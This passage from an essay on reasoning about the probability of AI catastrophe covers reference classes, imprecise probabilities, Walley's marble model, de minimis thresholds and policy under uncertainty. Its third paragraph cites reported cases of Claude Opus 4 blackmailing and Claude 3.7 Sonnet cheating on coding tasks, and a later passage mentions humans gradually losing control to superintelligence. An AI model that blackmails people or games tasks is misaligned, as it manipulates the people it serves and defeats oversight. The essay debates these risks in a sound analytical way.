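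We would expect a yearly panic if AI were dangerous, but also if it weren't and many people were nervous about it. Suppose the probability of at least one alarming incident in a year is 95 percent if catastrophe is coming and 80 percent if it isn't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should raise it to just under 12 percent after a year with such an incident. The details of the incident may reveal a lot about a particular company's security, but the fact that something alarming happened is weak evidence about whether catastrophe is coming.

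The two sides sometimes agree about what a model did but disagree about what their theories predict. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists cases from 2025 and earlier, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail and cheat too, so this behavior fits human-like drives better. Both may be partly right, since even human-like drives could be dangerous in a very powerful system.

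Friendly behavior raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is weak evidence of a model's real goals, because developers trained the model until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues object that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes this possibility seriously without specific evidence.

We can dismiss the poisoner because we have known many coworkers and almost none of them have poisoned anyone, which gives us a base rate from a very good reference class. For AI, the closest equivalent is the record of today's models, which millions of people use every day and which rarely do anything of the kind. How much this should reassure us depends on whether a superintelligence would belong in the same reference class as today's models.

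## What follows for someone who declines to give a probability?

Someone who has followed the disputes about reference classes and the evidence of 2026 could reasonably conclude that nobody knows enough about AI to justify one probability of catastrophe over another. This is a better kind of radical agnosticism than the kind based on counting possible futures, because it doesn't imply that catastrophe is improbable.

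*Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of very thin evidence. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. If you said there was a 40 percent chance that the next thing would be toothpaste, you would have trouble explaining why you hadn't said 30 or 60. Keynes already held that nobody can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix*.

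In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder describes three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. You know nothing about the colors in the third. The probability of drawing black from the first urn is 1/2. For the third, the principle of indifference gives an answer that depends on how you list the colors. The philosopher James Joyce concludes that you should have an exact credence only for the first urn, because an exact number for the others would imply evidence you don't have.

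Joyce's alternative is an imprecise credence, which represents your beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one number. The set is like a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and you hold an opinion only if all the members share it. If their probabilities for catastrophe run from 5 to 40 percent, you think catastrophe is less likely than not, but you have no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six.

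Defenders of single numbers reply that a number can reflect thin evidence by how easily it moves. Take one coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and another that nobody has ever tossed. Laplace's rule of succession gives both a 50 percent chance of heads. After one more head, it gives 50.5 percent for the first coin and 67 percent for the second. The encyclopedia grants this, but says it can't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin at the same odds, as many people do. (That preference may only be a habit from real life, where someone who offers you a bet on a strange coin probably knows something you don't.)

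### Why complete ignorance runs from 0 to 1

For someone who knows nothing at all, the range for catastrophe should run from 0 to 1. Such a person has no reason to treat any uncertain outcome differently from another, so the lowest probability on the committee, *a*, should be the same for all of them. On a list of a hundred mutually exclusive futures, each gets at least *a*, so *a* can't be more than 1 percent. A list of a thousand lowers the limit to 0.1 percent, and longer lists bring it as close to 0 as you like, so *a* must be 0. The lowest probability of "no catastrophe" is then 0 too, so the highest probability of catastrophe is 1.

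Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, shows that the only coherent credence that stays the same however we redescribe the possibilities is the set of all probability assignments. This captures Norton's idea that a completely ignorant person treats all uncertain outcomes alike, while still using probabilities.

A person with this range can't call catastrophe unlikely, or a "distant possibility" in that sense, because some members of the committee are almost sure of it. They can't call it likely either. They can still make a few claims that follow from logic, for example that a catastrophe before 2050 is no more probable than one at any time.

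Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely is compatible with any probability of catastrophe, as the coin-toss example showed, so it doesn't narrow the range.

Some skeptics who refuse to give a number aren't agnostic in this sense. They have checked a few dramatic claims about AI in a field they know, found them badly overstated, and decided that AI catastrophe isn't worth considering. One participant in a forum debate compared their reaction to being told that a space heater might summon a fire demon, rather than that it might set fire to the curtains. Dismissing a prediction this way is sometimes sensible, but it amounts to giving the prediction a very low probability, which needs reasons like any other probability.

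### A coin and two bets

Roger White's coin, which has the true statement about catastrophe on its heads side and the false one on its tails side, is also a problem for using a range of credences. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. Suppose the coin lands with "catastrophe" facing up. Each committee member's credence in heads becomes equal to its credence in catastrophe, so if those run from 0 to 1, your credence in heads does too. The same thing happens if "no catastrophe" faces up. You therefore know in advance that looking at the coin will replace your precise credence with that range, an effect philosophers call dilation.

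White thinks this counts against ranges, because the word on the coin seems irrelevant to how the coin landed. But the word is irrelevant, as before, only for someone whose credence in catastrophe is exactly 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the committee to a group of people who start with different views. They would all agree about the coin before seeing the word and disagree afterward, and none of them would have reasoned badly. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that other theories of rational belief also let people lose opinions as they gain evidence.

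Elga objects that declining to give a probability can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. With the first, you win $15 on tails and lose $10 on heads. With the second, you win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. If your range for the probability of heads is 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so it seems reasonable to refuse either one. But if you refuse both, you give up the $5 you would have gained however the coin landed.

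Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges of probabilities could forbid this. Other philosophers identified rules that do, and he conceded the point in an erratum. Those rules lead to strange choices in other cases, however. The encyclopedia also argues that ranges could describe our beliefs correctly even if nobody had found a good rule for acting on them.

### Ranges that never narrow

The most serious objection is that someone who starts with a range of 0 to 1 may never learn anything. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move a committee member at 1 percent up to about 50 percent. But it would also move a member at 0.01 percent up to about 1 percent, replacing the first, and there is always another member further down, so the range would still be 0 to 1. It would be equally wide after ten years of powerful AI behaving perfectly or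 ten years of near-disasters.

This problem, known as belief inertia, can arise even when every member of the committee learns from experience. Members differ in how firmly they hold their opinion of a coin, which can be measured in imaginary past tosses. One who starts at 90 percent for heads, as firmly as if they had already seen a million tosses, will still be at about 89.96 percent after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 real ones. Joyce mentions, without endorsing it, the idea of dismissing members who start close to 0 or 100 percent. Vallinder proves that this doesn't help, because the problem comes from stubborn members, not extreme ones. If the range starts at 10 to 90 percent, it will still include everything between 10 and 90 after any number of tosses.

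Joyce accepts inertia in such cases. If you know nothing about a coin, he says, you also don't know how the tosses should change your mind. That is a fair answer for a very strange coin, but Vallinder argues that the same answer would have to apply almost everywhere. Someone who keeps every member that their evidence doesn't exclude will have a range of 0 to 1 for any claim that their evidence neither proves nor refutes, including well-tested scientific theories.

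Dismissing more members would solve this, but it goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint about the principle of indifference. In *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Vallinder calls this a dilemma for anyone who adopts ranges to believe only what the evidence supports. He suggests either admitting that the choice of a starting range is partly a matter of taste or giving the members weights that change with the evidence.

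The objection is damaging to radical agnosticism about AI. Cowen appeals to the history of fire and printing, so he presumably thinks experience can teach us something about new technologies. A person with an inert range of probabilities couldn't learn anything from that history.

### Walley's marbles

Walley (1996) proposed a model whose ranges start at 0 to 1 but narrow as evidence comes in. His example is a bag of marbles when you don't even know which colors are possible. Statisticians call it the imprecise Dirichlet model, after the family of probability distributions it uses. If k of the N marbles drawn so far were red, the probability that the next one is red runs

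from k/(N + s) to (k + s)/(N + s).

Here s is the number of imaginary extra draws. The lower limit is the share of red draws if none of the extra ones were red, and the upper limit is the share if all of them were. Before the first draw, k and N are both 0, so the range is 0 to 1. Its width is s/(N + s), so the first s real draws cut it in half. According to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), Walley suggested setting s at 1 or 2. Bradley explains that s limits how stubborn the committee can be, since no member's starting opinion counts for more than s draws.

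Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, works through a case where the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The table compares Walley's range for the probability that the next marble is red with the single probability from treating every possible mix of the listed colors as equally likely.

| How we list the colors | Single probability | Walley's range, s = 2 |
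|---|---|---|
| Red; any other color | 25% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Red and ten other colors | 12% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Ten shades of red; any other color | 65% | 12.5% to 37.5% |

The single probability depends on the list of colors because the method adds one imaginary draw for each color we name. In Walley's model, the total number of imaginary draws stays at s, and the committee members disagree only about which colors were drawn, so we can split or merge colors without changing the range for red. According to Bradley, no single probability function can be independent of the list in this way, but Walley's ranges are, and they still converge on the truth as evidence accumulates.

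Using a range of probabilities also solves the puzzle of the cube factory. Before anyone measures a cube, the probability that its edge is at most 1 centimeter ranges from 0 to 1, whether we describe cubes by edge length or by face area. If an inspector then finds that 1,000 of 4,000 cubes are that small, the range shrinks to almost exactly 25 percent under either description.

Now apply the model to the two main reference classes for AI:

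| Past cases | Ended in extinction | Range, s = 1 | Range, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 major inventions | 0 | 0 to 1% | 0 to 2% |
| 12 more intelligent successors | 12 | 92% to 100% | 86% to 100% |

We can't lower these figures by thinking of more harmless endings or raise them by thinking of more lethal ones, though the ranges that people give in experiments do shift with the list. But the two classes give ranges that don't overlap. The model assumes that the next case belongs to the same class as the earlier ones, and the formula doesn't determine which class AI belongs to. If we count only superintelligent AIs, we have no cases, and the range is 0 to 1 again.

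Someone who gives the inventions 90 percent of the weight and the successors 10 percent gets a range of about 9 to 12 percent with s = 2. Someone who is unsure of the weights and would accept anything from 1 to 50 percent for the successors gets about 1 to 51 percent. This last person is probably the most reasonable kind of radical agnostic. They decline to give a number and admit they know very little, but evidence can still change their mind.

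### Futures nobody has listed

Walley's model also covers colors that nobody has thought of. After the six draws, with s = 2, the range is 0 to 25 percent for yellow, for purple, and for "any color we haven't seen yet". Naming more unseen colors doesn't make a new color any more likely.

Any list of AI futures needs a similar catch-all entry for what nobody has imagined. One forum writer says that a person can give catastrophe less than a 10 percent chance without being able to describe the other possibilities. The writer agrees with Cowen that the future is hard to predict, and thinks it is getting harder, but doesn't conclude that we are safe. The writer says that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe should make people highly concerned.

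You can consistently give catastrophe a probability of 10 percent and leave the other 90 percent undescribed, but the 10 percent has to cover catastrophes nobody has thought of as well as familiar ones. Suppose you give 5 percent to the catastrophes on your list, 35 percent to the harmless futures on it, and 60 percent to everything else. Your probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5 to 65 percent, depending on how much of that 60 percent is catastrophic. If catastrophe has the same share of the 60 percent as it has of the listed 40 percent, the total is 12.5 percent.

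A pessimist has the same problem in reverse. Someone who gives 35 percent to listed catastrophes, 5 percent to listed harmless futures and 60 percent to the catch-all could put the total probability of catastrophe anywhere between 35 and 95 percent. To narrow either range, we could look at how earlier surprises turned out. Nobody foresaw most of what printing or electricity would do, and humanity survived all of it, so perhaps most of the catch-all is harmless. But this treats AI as one more invention, and people dispute whether past inventions are the right reference class.

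### Ignoring small risks

Suppose someone does assign a probability to catastrophe, say 5 percent. If the catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of whatever we value, the expected loss is 50 units. Splitting it into 50 mutually exclusive routes of 0.1 percent each gives each route an expected loss of 1 unit, and the total is still 50. So for people who decide by expected value, it doesn't matter how they divide the catastrophe into routes.

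People often ignore risks below some threshold. American regulators, for example, often disregard a lifetime cancer risk of less than one in a million. If our threshold is 1 percent, we will take a 5 percent risk of catastrophe seriously when we consider it as a single risk. But if we split it into 50 equally likely routes, each has a probability of 0.1 percent, and we will ignore them all. The total risk is still 5 percent, but we would stop preparing for it just because someone had described it in more detail.

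Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should decide. (*De minimis* risks are those considered too small to bother with.) In their view, a threshold either makes us ignore risks that we shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or is impossible for ordinary people to apply. Suppose a policy will certainly kill one person, chosen at random from ten million. If we dismiss each person's one-in-ten-million risk as too small, we ignore a death that we know will happen.

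In another of their examples, an analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks. If one paint is safer than another only in some very unlikely situation, the two count as equally good under the threshold rule. But there is no reason to accept the more dangerous paint, even if the difference is tiny.

Comparing the threshold with the total risk, instead of with each route, would not fix the rule. If we add up every way a decision could go badly, the total will nearly always be above the threshold, so we couldn't ignore anything. We would also have to find all the routes first, which is the work the threshold was supposed to save us. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) return to the point that the rule causes problems whether we apply it locally or globally, in response to Aven and Seif, who defend it as useful for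 handling risk in practice. It may well be useful for paint, where analysts have agreed on what counts as one risk, but there is no such agreement for AI.

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* argues that we may ignore a possibility if it would be abnormal enough, rather than if it is improbable enough. This may avoid the problem with splitting. Any exact sequence of ten coin tosses is improbable but none is abnormal, so we couldn't make a catastrophe ignorable by splitting it according to how some coins land. But we would have to decide whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal. People who compare AI to the printing press will probably say yes, and people who compare it to a new species will say no.

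### Policy without a number

Some decisions require only a rough idea of the probability. For example, a safety measure might cost a thousandth of what an AI catastrophe would destroy and halve the chance of one. It would be worth the cost if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.2 percent. Someone whose range is 1 to 51 percent can support the measure without choosing a number. Someone whose range is 0 to 100 percent can't, because part of that range is below 0.2 percent.

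Someone who declines to give a probability could decide by comparing worst cases, which favors holding AI back if AI is the only danger. But if we hold AI back, something that AI would have prevented could destroy us. A completely ignorant person's probability for that also ranges from 0 to 1, so every option has the same worst case.

Cowen imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answers that we will face radical uncertainty whatever we do, because the old stability is ending. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks and keep America ahead for longer. If America waits, he expects a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He doesn't think countries could agree to slow down together when they can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

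This argument requires comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back, but it doesn't require a probability of catastrophe. If the two risks are equal, the benefits of AI favor going ahead, whether the risk is 1 percent or 40. If going ahead adds five percentage points of risk, the benefits have to be worth that increase. We can't infer from radical agnosticism that the difference is small. Cowen therefore needs his claims about China and American power to be right, and those are forecasts too.

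The end of the old stability also leaves choices open, such as how fast to build AI and how thoroughly to test it, and a real agnostic can have an opinion on these. Suppose every member of the committee thinks testing would cut the risk by a tenth, however large the risk is. Their estimates then range from 0 to 100 percent without testing and from 0 to 90 percent with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, but no member thinks testing makes things worse, and everyone except the member who puts the risk at 0 thinks it helps. So if testing has no drawbacks, even someone with no idea how large the risk is should support it. This may be why Cowen can fund alignment work without giving a number.

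In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing speculation as percentages makes it seem more authoritative than it is. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. They favor policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Their preference for resilience fits this approach, because a society that can withstand cyberattacks and epidemics is better off whether or not AI ever threatens everyone.

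Policies of this kind don't require a probability. If a measure costs 2 units and brings 3 in ordinary benefits, it is worth having even if catastrophe is impossible. A measure that costs 2 units, brings 1 in ordinary benefits, and saves another 100 if a catastrophe would otherwise happen is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. A government that rejects this second measure because nobody knows the probability does the same as one that is sure the probability is below 1 percent. One reader of the essay also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk if forecasts about that risk are so unreliable.

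Richard Chappell, a philosopher, draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. His argument is deliberately minimal:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 percent chance of this within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would long survive it, and even without sudden jumps in ability, people could gradually lose control.
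3. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment.
4. So AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell leaves open what the precautions should be. He is answering people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all.

This argument needs a lower limit on the probability, though not an exact number. The 1 percent is also a probability of superintelligence within five years, not of catastrophe. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being fatal, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, which is still alarming when it applies to all of humanity. But someone who puts the chance of it being fatal anywhere from 0 to 1 gets a lower limit of 0, and could say that "can't be confident" is true of almost anything. Chappell's best answer is that we aren't that ignorant, because we know that companies are trying to build superintelligence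 and that AI has improved quickly. An alien invasion is therefore a poor comparison.

In the discussion of Chappell's post, a critic objected that even a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within a decade wouldn't make safety work a good use of money, because companies and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. The critic has found a real gap in the argument, since a large risk is a reason to spend money only if spending it helps. Another commenter complained that such estimates can't be tested. If a decade passes without superintelligence, people who gave it a 2, 20 or even 60 percent chance can all defend their estimates. That is true of any single forecast, including an estimate of 0.002 percent.

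A last group defends Cowen by appealing to David Hume, who held that we learn about causes and effects only from experience. On this view, nobody can work out what a superintelligence would do just by thinking about it, and a long chain of plausible steps deserves particular suspicion. One essay of this kind argues that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, and advises people to widen their error bars, study existing systems, and spread their efforts across several possibilities, as Anthropic says it does.

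This advice mostly doesn't require a probability, but it makes very low ones harder to defend. If you think there is a 10 percent chance that future evidence will justify a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, your probability now should be at least 0.5 percent, because it should equal the average of what you expect to believe later. A reader of the essay went further and concluded that we should build stronger AI, perhaps under strict regulation, to get the evidence we lack. That conclusion requires at least an upper limit on the probability that the next system causes a catastrophe. Experience with weaker systems can provide this limit only if the stronger system is similar enough to them, and we can't check that by experience before we build it.
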